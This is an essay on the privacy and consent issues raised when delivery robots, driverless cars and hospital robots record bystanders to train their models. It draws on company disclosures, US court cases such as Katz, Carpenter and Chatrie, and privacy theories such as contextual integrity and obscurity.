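# Recording Passers-by to Train Robots: Privacy and Consent in Public Places

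## How learning robots come to record passers-by

A learning robot is a robot or vehicle whose makers train its control models on recordings from its own operation or from other machines in its fleet. Control models are the software that turns sensor readings into movement. Pavement delivery robots, driverless cars, hospital robots and research robots can all be learning robots. Because they work among people, they record people, many of whom are bystanders, meaning they neither operate the robot nor use its service. Default recording is recording that runs whenever the robot operates and gives the people in view no choice about it.

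Delivery robot fleets are no longer small. Serve Robotics, a Californian company that grew out of Uber, had more than 2,000 delivery robots at the end of 2025, according to its annual report to the American securities regulator (*Form 10-K*). Coco Robotics of Los Angeles runs roughly 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). MJ Burk Chun, a co-founder of Serve, told a conference that more people will walk beside a robot than will ever get a delivery from one (Lichtenberg, *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*, 2025).

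John Roberts of Chicago told reporters, in a story that MyJoyOnline carried, that the first delivery robot on his street had seemed "kind of neat". Soon afterwards, he and his family had to dodge another one while they were out, and he began to wonder what a family walk would be like among dozens of robots with lights and cameras. A recording of such a brief encounter can be sent far from the street where it was made.

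### From the sensor to the trained model

The robot first captures the family with its sensors. Cameras record images, LiDAR measures distance with laser light to produce a three-dimensional point cloud, and depth sensors add similar measurements. Some machines also carry microphones. Waymo, the driverless-car company, lists external cameras and microphones alongside LiDAR and radar. Leaving out the colour camera does not make the people in the data anonymous. The law firm CMS points out in *Data protection and Physical AI* that point clouds contain body silhouettes and gait patterns, which, combined with place and time, often make it possible to identify a person.

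Computers on the robot then interpret the signals. Serve's models identify pavement surfaces, doorways, traffic signals, vehicles and pedestrians, and predict where the moving ones will go next. According to Serve Robotics' account of its safety standards, fixed rules keep the robot's resulting movements within set limits. None of this requires the robot to save the images, because the computer can process them in temporary memory and discard them at once, a design that CMS counts as proven. But remote supervisors monitor Serve's fleet through streamed video and help at crossings, so someone in another city may watch passers-by live.

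A ring buffer, which continuously overwrites itself, is a middle option between discarding all video and keeping all of it. If the buffer holds thirty seconds, each new second of video replaces the oldest one, and the footage of the family is gone half a minute after they have passed. If a set event such as a collision occurs before then, the system copies the buffer's contents to permanent storage, so the saved clip includes the moments that led up to the event.

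Engineers decide which events a vehicle records, and a buffer that keeps evidence of crashes can collect footage of pedestrians if they give it a different trigger. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each trigger combines yes-or-no tests on the vehicle and its surroundings, such as whether the image contains a person, or more than five people. Several triggers can run at once, and as soon as any of them fires, the logger saves the current contents of its cache. A language model writes the triggers from requests in plain English. One example in the paper is a request to collect "rare pedestrian interactions in urban rain scenarios".

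This kind of selection also changes which moments are kept. *The Smart Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) describes a vehicle recorder that scores short stretches of data by their value and deletes the low-scoring ones when storage runs short. *Smart Black Box 2.0* (Feng, Yao and Atkins, 2021) adds software that looks for anomalies in the video and gives them priority. Such a recorder keeps footage of fewer people than a continuous one would, but the footage it keeps is more likely to show someone stumbling or running into the road.

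Developers also save every sensor stream to disk in complete logs. Many call these logs rosbags, after the file format of the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework. CMS considers them indispensable for finding faults, but also a comprehensive record of the place where the robot worked. They include everybody who came within range. Cost limits this recording, but only loosely. For *A Large Scale Event-based Detection Dataset for Automotive* (2020), researchers recorded 39 hours of driving with one camera behind a car's windscreen. The recordings filled about 750 gigabytes, although this type of camera produces less data than an ordinary one. Reis and colleagues call it economically prohibitive to collect everything from a fully equipped vehicle. Yet NVIDIA, which supplies Serve's on-board computers, reports in *How Serve Robotics Achieved 99.8% Success for Last-Mile Autonomous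 Delivery* that the fleet logs about a million miles a month. That comes to nearly 170 billion samples of images and LiDAR, or about 170,000 per mile.

The data then have to leave the robot. Serve Robotics' machines return to a depot at night for charging and maintenance. The company's job advertisement for a *Director of Product, Data Flywheel* describes a data lifecycle that begins with offloading on the machines and at depots and ends with training, testing and validation.

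The next step is to label the images for the training software by marking what each one contains, for example with an outline around each pedestrian. Encord, which sells labelling software, advises customers to label selectively and concentrate on rare cases and known failures. People labelled the windscreen recordings by hand, while Serve Robotics has advertised for a specialist to design an automatic labelling system. When people do the labelling, a stranger may study a bystander frame by frame, long after the encounter.

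Training adjusts the model's parameters until its output fits the examples, which may be labelled images or the actions of a human operator who took over in a difficult spot. Bolei Zhou, Coco's chief AI scientist, wants to use both the takeovers and the fleet's ordinary video. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (2025), he describes a plan to pretrain a navigation model on the company's growing store of street recordings, much as language models learn from text on the internet. Pretraining generally needs few hand-made labels and benefits from more data, so it becomes worth keeping uneventful clips, such as one of a family on a pavement, that a ring buffer would overwrite. The company sends the improved model back to the fleet, and the robots meet more people. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, called this cycle a "durable flywheel" when Serve Robotics (2026) announced its results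 for 2025.

### Why people have to be in the picture

A machine that moves among people has to detect them to avoid hitting them. Industrial robots long did this with very little information. As CMS explains, a conventional safety laser scanner transmits essentially a single bit, indicating whether something has entered the protected zone, and only trained staff had access to the robot's cell. A delivery robot has no cell, so its designers rely on detailed images of everything and everyone nearby instead of a barrier, and the robot cannot operate in public without that perception.

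The case for recording passers-by rests on the software's need to learn from examples how to interpret people. Some of these examples are rare. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot froze in front of a pet baby goat, which its training data had not covered. A clip of a pet goat will probably show its owner too. Other examples are common but differ between cities. Burk Chun remarked that each city has its own way of walking, and Serve's cautious routing for Los Angeles traffic worked badly in Miami Beach. People also behave differently when a robot is there. For the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Robots Among Us* (2022), observers watched delivery robots in a shared space and noted that when a robot stopped, people would stop too, look at the face on its front, and then edge around it or change direction completely. Footage of the same pavement without a robot would not show this. In *Vehicle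 User Privacy*, the driverless-car company Motional gives recognising pedestrian behaviour as a reason for recording people with its external cameras and microphones.

Simulation might reduce the need to record real pedestrians, and Serve tests its robots in thousands of simulated scenarios. But the law firm Foley & Lardner, in its summary of an industry talk, relays the view that no simulation prepares a fleet for a crosswalk full of people who have never seen a robot. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, an academic study of online videos, reports that developers have trouble foreseeing the problems of real deployment, which partly supports this view. Simulation can also involve recording, since Coco reconstructs some of its simulated streets from video that its robots took on real ones.

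Much of this argument comes from firms that profit from the data. It is plausible as a case for training models on some real pedestrians, but it does not establish that a model needs footage of everyone who walks past, or needs anyone's face in focus.

### Perceiving, storing and training

The phrase "the robot records people" covers several acts. The robot perceives a person so that it can steer, the operator stores the images, and a developer trains a model on them. Each act needs its own justification, because a good reason for one does not justify the next.

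A robot needs to detect a child on the pavement to avoid them, but that does not justify keeping the picture after the robot has passed. A crash can provide a new reason to keep video. In March 2026, a Serve robot crashed into a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot crashed into another. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Kashani explained the first crash partly from the robot's video, which showed that the glass was hard to see. Someone waiting at such a shelter might accept being in that clip, since an investigator has to find out what went wrong. Training a glass detector on the clip is a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the original one. Licensing the clip to another company is a different secondary use, and the crash does not justify it.

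Perceiving passers-by, storing the footage and training on it are separate acts, and stopping each would have a different effect. Without perception, the robot would immediately start running into people. Without storage, it would steer as before, but crash investigators would have less evidence. If the company stopped training on the footage, its current robots would work as before, but future ones would probably improve more slowly.

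Companies can argue that training also improves safety, because a better model protects later pedestrians. This is a fair point for a company's own navigation software. But the benefit is statistical, comes later and goes mostly to other people, so the company has to weigh it separately and cannot justify training by the urgency of emergency braking. Corporate language tends to blur this difference. On its page *Safety & Privacy*, Serve states that it collects "only what we need to navigate safely", but its *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists training AI models among the secondary purposes of its robots' data. CMS draws a sharper line for Europe, where it says a robot may process what its sensors capture in order to navigate but may not retain all of it.

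### Why consent does not work on a pavement

The usual way to justify using somebody's image is to ask for their consent. A customer can at least read and accept terms in an app before the robot sets off, but a bystander has no contract with anyone involved. CMS concludes that people who come across a delivery robot in the street cannot realistically give consent. There is hardly time to ask, since a walker and a robot approaching each other at walking pace close a twenty-metre gap in about seven seconds. The camera may have the walker in view throughout, along with as many as forty other people at a busy crossing.

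Refusing to be recorded is even harder. The robot must still detect people who refuse so that it doesn't hit them, so a refusal could cover only storage and training. To honour it, the operator would have to find the person in the footage, which may require the identification they wanted to avoid. Otherwise, people can only keep out of the robot's way. Roberts objected that his family had to give way on "the one strip reserved for walking", and people who need that strip to get anywhere are not agreeing to be recorded when they stay on it.

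Even bystanders who investigate a robot may not learn what recording they could refuse. In Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, Brittany Postnikoff, a security researcher who studies how robots influence people, describes trying to find out what assistance robots recorded at Incheon airport in South Korea, where she came across them in 2019. She learned from news articles that the airport had deployed the robots and LG had developed them, but she found no privacy policy for them on either organisation's website and no clear division of responsibility. She proposes signs with a web address or QR code and, as a fallback, a button on the robot that explains its sensors and lets people opt out of what it has already collected. She concedes that the robot may hold a great deal of information about someone by the time they touch the button.

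Recording passers-by without valid consent may still be acceptable, but whoever records them has to justify it on grounds other than their agreement.

### Who is involved

Postnikoff's question about responsibility can have several answers at once. The operator runs the robot at a particular site and typically decides why it records there. The manufacturer often provides the software that connects the fleet. Under European law, according to CMS's analysis, the manufacturer handles the data on the operator's behalf but becomes responsible itself once it uses them for its own purposes, above all to train models across the fleet. Serve has both roles because it designs and operates its delivery robots. A cloud host may store the files, and contractors may see them. Serve says that service providers and group companies in Mexico, the Philippines and Colombia support its operations, including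 remote control.

Customers can also end up in the footage. Oberoi reported in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that two customers sued Coco and Serve in Illinois in October 2026. They allege that the robots scan the faces and hands of customers and passers-by, and that the companies keep customers' data for AI training. Both companies deny this.

The outside recipients of robot data vary widely. Coco passes information about obstacles to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, and few pedestrians would object to that. Serve, by contrast, has begun to license video and LiDAR recordings to other AI companies, which train their own models on them and may never put a robot on the street where the recordings were made. Serve warned investors in its annual report that this business depends on its continued ability to collect the data lawfully, and it listed bystander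 recordings among the subjects on which the law is in some cases unclear or inconsistent.

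## What privacy a person can expect in public

A company that cannot get passers-by to consent may argue that it does not need their consent because a pavement is not private. The rule of thumb is that people may record anything they may see on the street. There are good arguments for this rule. Pedestrians show their faces, clothes and companions to everyone they pass, and they cannot make strangers forget what they saw. A camera arguably just helps strangers remember it better. A law against recording people in public would also ban many tourist photos and dashcam videos, and it would protect information that people had already shown to everyone on the street.

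In American debates, the rule is usually based on the Supreme Court's *Katz v. US* (1967), a case about the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and listened while a man named Katz passed on betting information. In a concurring opinion, Justice John Marshall Harlan set out a two-part test, later adopted by courts, for when a person has an expectation of privacy, meaning that they may count on nobody observing or recording them. The person must have shown that they expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Harlan added that people who leave things in plain view have shown no intention of keeping them private, and that people who talk in the open cannot reasonably expect that nobody will overhear. By this reasoning,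 a pedestrian on a busy street seems to fail the test.

Katz won even though he was in a public phone booth, partly made of glass, where anyone could watch him. The majority reasoned that he had shut the door against "the uninvited ear", and that the Constitution may protect what a person tries to keep private even in an area open to the public. The judges considered where he was and also what he had let others see or hear.

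### A limit on the police is not a licence for companies

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government. If a pedestrian has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the constitutional sense, the police may watch them without a warrant, but this does not determine what a delivery company may do. Other laws can restrict private conduct that the Amendment does not cover, such as a neighbour opening someone's post. In *Katz*, the Supreme Court majority wrote that a person's right to be let alone by other people is "left largely to the law of the individual States". Whether a bystander has a claim against a company under state law depends on that state's statutes and cases.

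In *Security Robots Are Invading Your Privacy! Or Are They???* (2020), the security robot maker Knightscope asks whether constant video of people without their knowledge or consent violates their privacy. It answers "Sorry, but no" and cites the *Katz* test. That test limits the police, but Knightscope treats it as permission for a private company to record. The post also reduces the case to the claim that nobody has an expectation of privacy in a public place, although Katz was using a public telephone booth and won.

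In the same post, Knightscope says its robots' monitoring involves no exchange of personally identifiable information, because clients receive only an image of a person and typically already have one from an access badge. But a client with badge photographs can match them to the video and identify the person by name. Knightscope also argues that shops, banks and hospitals film everyone anyway, about 75 times a day for the average American by its figures. This argument assumes that widespread recording changes what people expect, and Knightscope is partly relying on its own industry's conduct when it makes it.

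The Fourth Amendment can still apply to a private company that works for the police. In a Baltimore case described below, a district court treated a surveillance contractor as a government actor. This area of law also matters to robot companies that give stored video to investigators, because it affects what the police must do to get the footage.

### When single sightings add up to tracking

The rule that anyone may record what anyone may see now has exceptions, even when applied to the police. It matched the law most closely in 1983, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Knotts*. Officers had used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because a car on public roads is in plain view, but warned that other principles might apply to more sweeping surveillance.

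In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS tracker to a car. The Court based its decision on the trespass to the vehicle, but five justices, in two opinions, concluded that the tracking itself intruded on privacy. They reasoned that before GPS, following someone for weeks took so many officers that it rarely happened, so people could reasonably assume that nobody was keeping a record of all their trips, even though each trip was visible.

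*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this to mobile phones. The police had obtained a week of a suspect's location records from a wireless carrier. The records logged his position an average of about 101 times a day, but only to within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court still held that obtaining them was a search, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements.

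The Baltimore case comes closest to a robot fleet, because the cameras there recorded everyone. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), planes photographed about 90 per cent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, weather permitting. They took one picture a second, each covering roughly 32 square miles. The city's contract limited the resolution to one pixel per person, so people appeared as dots. After a serious crime, analysts could follow the dots at the scene backwards and forwards in time.

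A panel of three judges first upheld the programme. According to *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021), the panel considered it only short-term surveillance of public movements by a system that could not identify particular people. The full court reversed that decision by eight votes to seven. It held that accessing the data was a search because the programme let the police make deductions from the whole of people's movements, and that running it without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. Mondaq's *Fourth Circuit Changes Course* quotes the court's explanation that "prolonged tracking" opened an "intimate window" into a person's life.

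In June 2026 the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) made duration matter much less than it had in earlier cases. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, the police used a warrant to obtain the locations of nearby phones from Google. The government argued that two hours of such data revealed too little to count as a search. Six justices disagreed, five of them in a majority opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. She wrote that even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that Fourth Amendment protection begins before an intrusion has gone too far. The two-hour limit did not help the government either, because the police could pick those hours, with hindsight, from a database that covered everything. The justices did not decide whether the warrant had made the search lawful.

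The best arguments against this line of decisions come from two of the justices. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for other reasons, asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade privacy when an officer could lawfully tail the same man for two hours. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, stressed that the search centred on a public place and that the suspect had chosen to share his location with Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) nonetheless predicts that the decision will reach well beyond Google, for example to the location data in Starbucks' app.

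It is unsettled how the justices would treat a police request for robot footage. The Supreme Court distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had followed a car only on public roads, whereas phones go into homes and doctors' surgeries. In this respect, video from a pavement robot looks more like the tracking in *Knotts*. But the government's argument that the suspect had volunteered his data to a company would be much weaker for a bystander, who never opened an account or switched anything on. Gorsuch reached the result by his own reasoning, treating the location record as the suspect's electronic diary. That reasoning would probably not help someone who merely appears in another party's video.

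These cases set no rule for private operators, but they weaken the premise that being seen by many strangers, one at a time, is the same as being seen by someone who collects all the sightings. A robot that passes a pedestrian once does not track them. But if a commuter passed one company's robots four times a day, the company would hold twenty sightings after a working week, each with a time and a place. That is far fewer than the roughly 700 points in a week of Carpenter's phone records, but each sighting is accurate to within metres and may show who was walking beside the commuter. The sightings become tracking if someone links the clips.

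### Contextual integrity

Knightscope's post opens with dictionary definitions of privacy, the first being apart from other people or concealed from their view. By that definition, nobody on a pavement has any privacy. *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, by Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues, came out of a 2017 workshop and lists several other definitions, including control over access to oneself and freedom from the "public gaze", which covers video surveillance in public. The control-based definition is hard to apply on a street, where people have never been able to control who looks at them.

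Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed an account of privacy that does not rely on dividing places into public and private. Under this account, which she calls contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in line with the norms of the setting it came from. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she describes a flow by its subject (the person the information is about), its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the norm that governs its transmission, such as confidentiality, reciprocity or sale. A change to any of these can breach the norms of the setting, even if the information is the same and was never secret.

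Take a man who walks with a slight limp. He is the subject in all three columns of the table.

| | A neighbour sees him | A robot avoids him | A buyer receives the footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The man, by walking past | The man, by walking past | The company that runs the robot |
| Recipient | Someone he can see and may know | The robot's on-board computer | An AI developer he has never heard of |
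| Type of information | That he is limping today | His position, speed and likely path | Video and LiDAR of his whole gait, with time and place |
| Transmission norm | Notice in passing, be discreet | Use at once to keep clear, then discard | Keep, copy and reuse under a commercial licence |

The neighbour may well learn the most, because they can guess that the man's hip is bad again. The man has little reason to object, since neighbours have always noticed such things, he can see the neighbour looking, and custom expects some tact. The robot that steers round him is new to the street, but it uses his gait much as a cyclist does when they notice a slow walker, leave more room and then forget him. If a remote supervisor watches the video, a person also receives the information, and the comparison with the cyclist fits less well.

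When a company sells a recording of a man walking with a limp, it has an interest in passing the information on, he cannot see who receives it, and the recording is detailed enough for software to measure his stride. The norm on the pavement is that people notice and move on, but a contract to which he is not a party governs the sale. The rule that anyone may record what anyone may see does not account for these differences, because it applies only to the first moment of exposure.

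Nissenbaum's account is weak here because norms take time to form, and there are no settled ones for pavement robots. Treating every departure from custom as a violation would rule out even useful changes, such as the first street lamps. She therefore treats a departure as a reason to examine whether the new flow of information serves the people affected and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Using a robot to detect pedestrians passes this test fairly easily, since a pavement exists for people to walk on safely. Selling the footage needs some other justification. Rueben and colleagues suggested that robots might one day recognise each context and follow its privacy rules automatically, and described this as completely new research for their field. People would first have to agree on what those rules were.

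### Obscurity as protection

Most people in a crowd rely on nobody paying attention to them. Woodrow Hartzog, a legal scholar who spoke at the same workshop, has argued in several works that this obscurity deserves protection even though it falls short of secrecy. In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), he and Frederic Stutzman wrote that information is obscure when it lacks at least one of the things people need to find or understand it: search visibility, unprotected access, identification and clarity.

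These factors were developed for the internet, but they also fit robot footage well. A clip of a woman crying at a bus stop is obscure as long as it is unlabelled and stored among thousands of hours of pavement footage. An automatic labelling system makes it searchable. A data licence gives others access to it, face matching or a familiar route identifies her, and the minutes of video before and after may make clear why she was crying. A passer-by at the time could have seen everything the footage shows.

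Joel Reidenberg, another legal scholar, argued in *Privacy in Public* (2014) that what people do in public was once obscure, then became accessible, and is now transparent. He concluded that asking what privacy people reasonably expect no longer protects them, because technology keeps reducing what they can expect. He preferred to ask whether the conduct concerns public governance, which would make a politician's speech more open to recording than a stranger's errand. Gorsuch raised a related problem in *Chatrie*, that nobody knows whether the *Katz* test concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they should expect. If the test depends on what people actually expect, companies could weaken its protection by recording so much that people stop expecting privacy.

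The obscurity argument is a good description of how people manage in cities, but a weaker guide to what a company must do, because obscurity comes in degrees and bystanders can rarely tell how much they have left. Engineers can still use it, because each of the four factors depends partly on design decisions.

### What defenders of recording reply

One reply is that people are already free to photograph and film strangers in public. Street photographers, journalists and tourists do so without asking, and open societies benefit from it. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), an American appeals court upheld a man's right to film police officers making an arrest on Boston Common. If he may film and keep the clip forever, it seems arbitrary to forbid the same recording by a robot.

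This is a good argument against any general ban on cameras in public. It supports default recording much less, because the reasons for protecting the freedom to photograph do not easily apply to it. Photographers choose a subject, usually to express something or to hold somebody to account, whereas a robot that records by default does not choose whom it films. A stranger who notices a photographer can also turn away or object. A company could answer that training data also help create something new and useful, and that repeating a lawful act does not make it unlawful. The main dispute is over the second claim, which the *Jones* and *Carpenter* decisions rejected for the police but no constitutional ruling settles for private firms. A restriction that respected photographers would limit how much a company collects, how long it keeps the material and what it does with it, but not filming itself.

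The social benefits that others cite, above all the safety that better navigation models may bring, can justify an intrusion on privacy but can't show that none took place. In *Chatrie*, the justices first decided that the police had carried out a search, then left it to another court to decide whether the search was reasonable. Companies should likewise decide whether they are intruding before they weigh the benefit, because someone who starts from the benefit is likely to skip asking whether a smaller collection would have produced most of it.

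Footage that identifies nobody now can often be used to identify people later, which weakens the third reply, that nobody is harmed if nobody is identified. Training a navigation model does require data on how people walk rather than their names, and if a developer has removed every practical means of identification and destroyed the originals, much of the concern goes away. Far more often, the people in the footage just haven't been identified yet. The warrant in *Chatrie* shows how easily anonymised records can be linked to names once their holder chooses, or is legally required, to identify them. Google first gave the police anonymised locations for 19 phones within 150 metres of the credit union. The officers narrowed the list to nine and received further anonymised movements for those phones, including trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Google then supplied three names.

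### Where the expectation changes

People on a pavement can expect others to see them. A robot that uses what it sees to steer and then discards it intrudes on their privacy little more than a stranger would. Their expectation of privacy changes at five points, and an operator can check each one separately.

The first is permanence. Unlike a glance, a recording lasts until somebody deletes it, and promised deletions don't always happen. Baltimore's police commissioner had told the city that unanalysed images from its surveillance planes would be deleted after 45 days. An audit by New York University's Policing Project, which the Fourth Circuit cites, found that for the first three months the programme kept everything indefinitely because of technical problems and officers' unfamiliarity with it. Later, whenever the police asked about a day on which the planes had recorded something relevant,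 the contractor kept all of that day's images. The police made so many requests that images from most days were kept. A robot fleet that saves the full log after every incident could also end up keeping most of its recordings without anyone having decided to keep everything.

The scale of recording matters because it lets someone search for a person later. The planes over Baltimore gathered nearly 6.7 million images. After the programme ended, the city deleted all but 14.2 per cent of them, and its lawyers argued that this left the plaintiffs with little to sue over. The judges replied that the city could select the useful images only because it had first recorded movements across Baltimore. Operators who publicise how little they retain should expect the same answer, although early deletion still protects most bystanders from later searches.

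People in footage are often identified by combining it with a second source. A single pixel is not enough to identify anyone, but the Baltimore contract provided for combining the aerial images with street cameras and number-plate readers, so a report on a dot in those images could include a picture taken from the ground. A company will underestimate this risk if it assesses its footage without considering what other data a recipient could combine with it.

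A viewer can infer sensitive facts about a person from an ordinary sight. In *Chatrie* the government argued that one stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit. But video can reveal it by showing a bandaged hand, a walking frame or an anxious partner. Passers-by can draw such conclusions too, but they rarely write them down, and they do not draw them about everyone who went through the door that month. How much an image reveals also depends heavily on the place.

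Pedestrians are least able to foresee secondary uses of footage. The phone records in *Carpenter* existed partly to help wireless carriers find weak spots in their networks, but they became evidence about a string of robberies. In Baltimore, the auditors found that nothing stopped the police from reusing images kept for one investigation in another. Training a model on navigation footage is a milder change of purpose than a prosecution, and many people might accept it if asked. They might not accept the sale of the footage to an unknown developer, and a company that keeps it for years could think of uses that nobody could have asked them about when it was recorded.

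## Judging the place: hospitals, churches, campuses and other shared spaces

A clip of a man leaning on his daughter's arm reveals little if it was filmed on a shopping street, but it suggests that one of them is ill if it was filmed in the corridor outside a cancer ward. An operator therefore has to judge each place before recording there. Some places, such as consulting rooms, are plainly private, and few people would send a camera into one. The harder cases are semi-sensitive places, such as hospital corridors and churches, which are open to the public or to many visitors but where a person's presence or behaviour reveals something intimate.

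### Assessing a site before recording

Before the robot records anything, someone should walk its route during the hours it will work and look around from the height of its cameras. They should find out who owns or manages the site, because the owner can set conditions or turn the robot away. They should also check whether people can avoid the robot and still do what they came for. A patient on a hospital trolley can't choose another route, as a pedestrian often can by crossing the road.

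The assessor then considers what a stranger would learn about people just from seeing them there, and whether children or patients, who may be unable to refuse, are present. The assessor should also check open doors and screens separately. Staff stop noticing the names on a whiteboard, but a camera records them, and a 360-degree camera can film inside the rooms on both sides of a corridor at once.

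Judging a place also involves establishing who can authorise recording, because the person who can let the robot in often cannot. A hospital's facilities manager can admit a delivery robot but cannot waive a patient's rights. Sometimes a technician makes the decision to record without realising it. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the service logs of Spot, the company's four-legged robot, may contain images and sound unless someone has disabled "Log Images" in the robot's administration console. A site that approved Spot for inspections could therefore record its visitors because nobody changed that setting.

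The table applies these questions to five places. The last column is a cautious starting point, which local law may tighten.

| Place | Who controls it, and who else has a say | Can people avoid the robot? | What a recording may reveal | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Usually the city, which cannot consent for pedestrians | Often, by crossing the road | Usually little; some front doors and children | Store short clips of set events |
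| Station | The rail company or transport authority | Rarely at gates and on platforms | Travel habits, companions, phone screens | Store nothing at bottlenecks; collect training data at quiet times |
| School | The school; parents also have a say | No, since pupils must attend | Children's faces, names, friendships and difficulties | Store nothing while pupils are present, unless parents have agreed |
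| Place of worship | The congregation or its governing body | Only by keeping away from part of the building | Belief, grief, private prayer | Store no video of visitors; take notes or recruit volunteers |
| Hospital corridor | The hospital; patients keep their own rights | Patients often cannot | Illness, treatment, names on boards and monitors | Discard images after steering, unless a written agreement covers patient information |

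How much the operator can justify storing depends on the place. Storing recordings is harder to justify in a station than on a pavement, mainly because passengers have to pass through the gates. In a school, nearly everybody in view is a child who is legally obliged to be there. Adults in a church have chosen to come, but a recording of them can reveal their religion. A hospital corridor combines most of these problems, since patients cannot easily leave and their presence reveals something about their health.

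The type of place is only a guide to how sensitive recording there is, so the assessor has to walk the route. A pavement outside an abortion clinic needs the same rules as a hospital, and one by a school gate at the start of the day needs the same rules as a school. A hospital's service tunnel at night may be less sensitive than a busy street.

Stations and hospitals already have security cameras, which weakens any claim that people there expect no cameras. But those cameras normally stay where the site's owner installed them and are used for that site. A robot films as it moves past each doorway, and its maker may want the footage to improve machines elsewhere.

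### Moxi and the hospital data

The largest test of these questions in hospitals involves Moxi, a one-armed, 300-pound robot that carries medicines, laboratory samples and supplies. Its maker, Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, has placed it in more than 25 American hospitals. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) cites Moxi and Tesla's cars as machines that record by default. It also cites a social media post by Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, reporting that the company had collected 140 terabytes of operational data from hospitals.

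The collection has grown quickly since. In October 2025, Diligent Robotics (2025) described three years of data from over 1.25 million deliveries, which it expected to grow to petabytes (thousands of terabytes) the following year. It also planned to expand into housing for older people. Harjatin Baweja, the company's machine learning lead, later put the dataset at "close to 500 TB" in a case study by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and said the robots collected several terabytes a day. At three terabytes a day, 500 terabytes would accumulate in less than six months, so either the company discards much of what the robots collect or the daily rate rose recently.

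These figures do not show whether patients appear in the data. Operational data can include laser scans, arm movements and records of lift rides as well as video, and Diligent has not published a breakdown.

In January 2026, Serve bought Diligent for about $29 million in shares, subject to adjustments. Serve Robotics (2026) announced that "every interaction navigated" by Moxi, Diligent's hospital robot, would feed into a shared autonomy stack, the common software that steers its robots. Kashani said the two fleets would over time share "one data flywheel", and repeated this goal in *Welcoming Diligent Robotics* after the purchase was complete. In Nissenbaum's terms, this would be a new flow of information, from a hospital ward to a pavement robot. Neither announcement shows that hospital images have already been used to train a pavement robot.

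In August 2026, Diligent Robotics (2026) began to roll out Moxi 2.0, a new version of its robot with upgraded cameras and what it calls a World Model. Developers generally use this term for a model that learns to predict how a robot's surroundings will change. Diligent has started to train its model on the fleet's deployments, and each round of training in the cloud produces an update for the robots. The company said the new machines capture "richer signals from the full complexity of working hospitals". One of the first customers was Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where a fleet of three Moxis has made more than 40,000 deliveries. The announcement did not address patient privacy.

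In its annual report, Serve Robotics described the video and LiDAR data it licenses to other companies as obtained "through our robots", but did not specify whether those robots include Moxi. A hospital that uses Moxi should get the company's answer in writing.

### What the company and its hospitals disclose

Rochester Regional Health's *Meet Moxi* (2023) states that the robot is not authorised to enter any patient room. Fortune (2022) reported that Moxi stayed out of the rooms, though nurses would send it to wave from outside. Serve, however, told investors that Moxi enters "patient care areas", and Thomaz told AWS that it could deliver equipment to a cardiac patient's room on admission. These accounts are compatible if deliveries end at the door, since a ward corridor is also a patient care area. Policies may also differ between hospitals. Even from outside, the robot can have a room in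 view, and when it waves to a patient from the doorway, it is probably close enough to film them.

The hospitals have said less about recording. Rochester's announcement mentions "an array of sensors" and mapping. UT Southwestern's *A fresh face with a different kind of “moxie”* explains that staff track Moxi's every move and time its deliveries, which include samples from the neonatal intensive care unit, but it does not mention cameras. WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’: Moxi the ‘cobot’ makes the rounds at Delaware hospital* reports that when a visitor worried that the robot could harm patients by mistake, hospital officials assured her that it did not interact with patients. That was a reasonable answer to her question, but a robot can still record people it does not interact with.

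A patient would have trouble finding Diligent Robotics' own rules on recording. The company's *Privacy Policy*, in force since June 2020, covers data from its website. Its public FAQ describes lifts and locking drawers but not cameras, and refers hospitals to a password-protected portal for more material.

Baweja's remarks to AWS are the most direct public explanation. "We blur the faces and text that Moxi sees", he said, in case the robot passes a whiteboard with a patient's name on it, and the company does this "in accordance with client contracts". The blurring suggests that Diligent expects some faces and names to appear in the images, although the faces could belong to staff or visitors. Blurring protects people, but how much depends on when it happens and whether the company keeps the originals. The case study explains neither, and patients normally cannot read the contracts.

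### When US health privacy law applies

The main federal law on medical privacy in the United States is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and their business associates, which are companies that handle protected health information for them. This information concerns a person's health, care or payment for care and can be linked to that person. HIPAA probably covers a video of a recognisable patient on a cardiac ward if the hospital or its contractor holds the file. Some recordings made inside a hospital fall outside the law, such as a video of a cleaner in an empty corridor.

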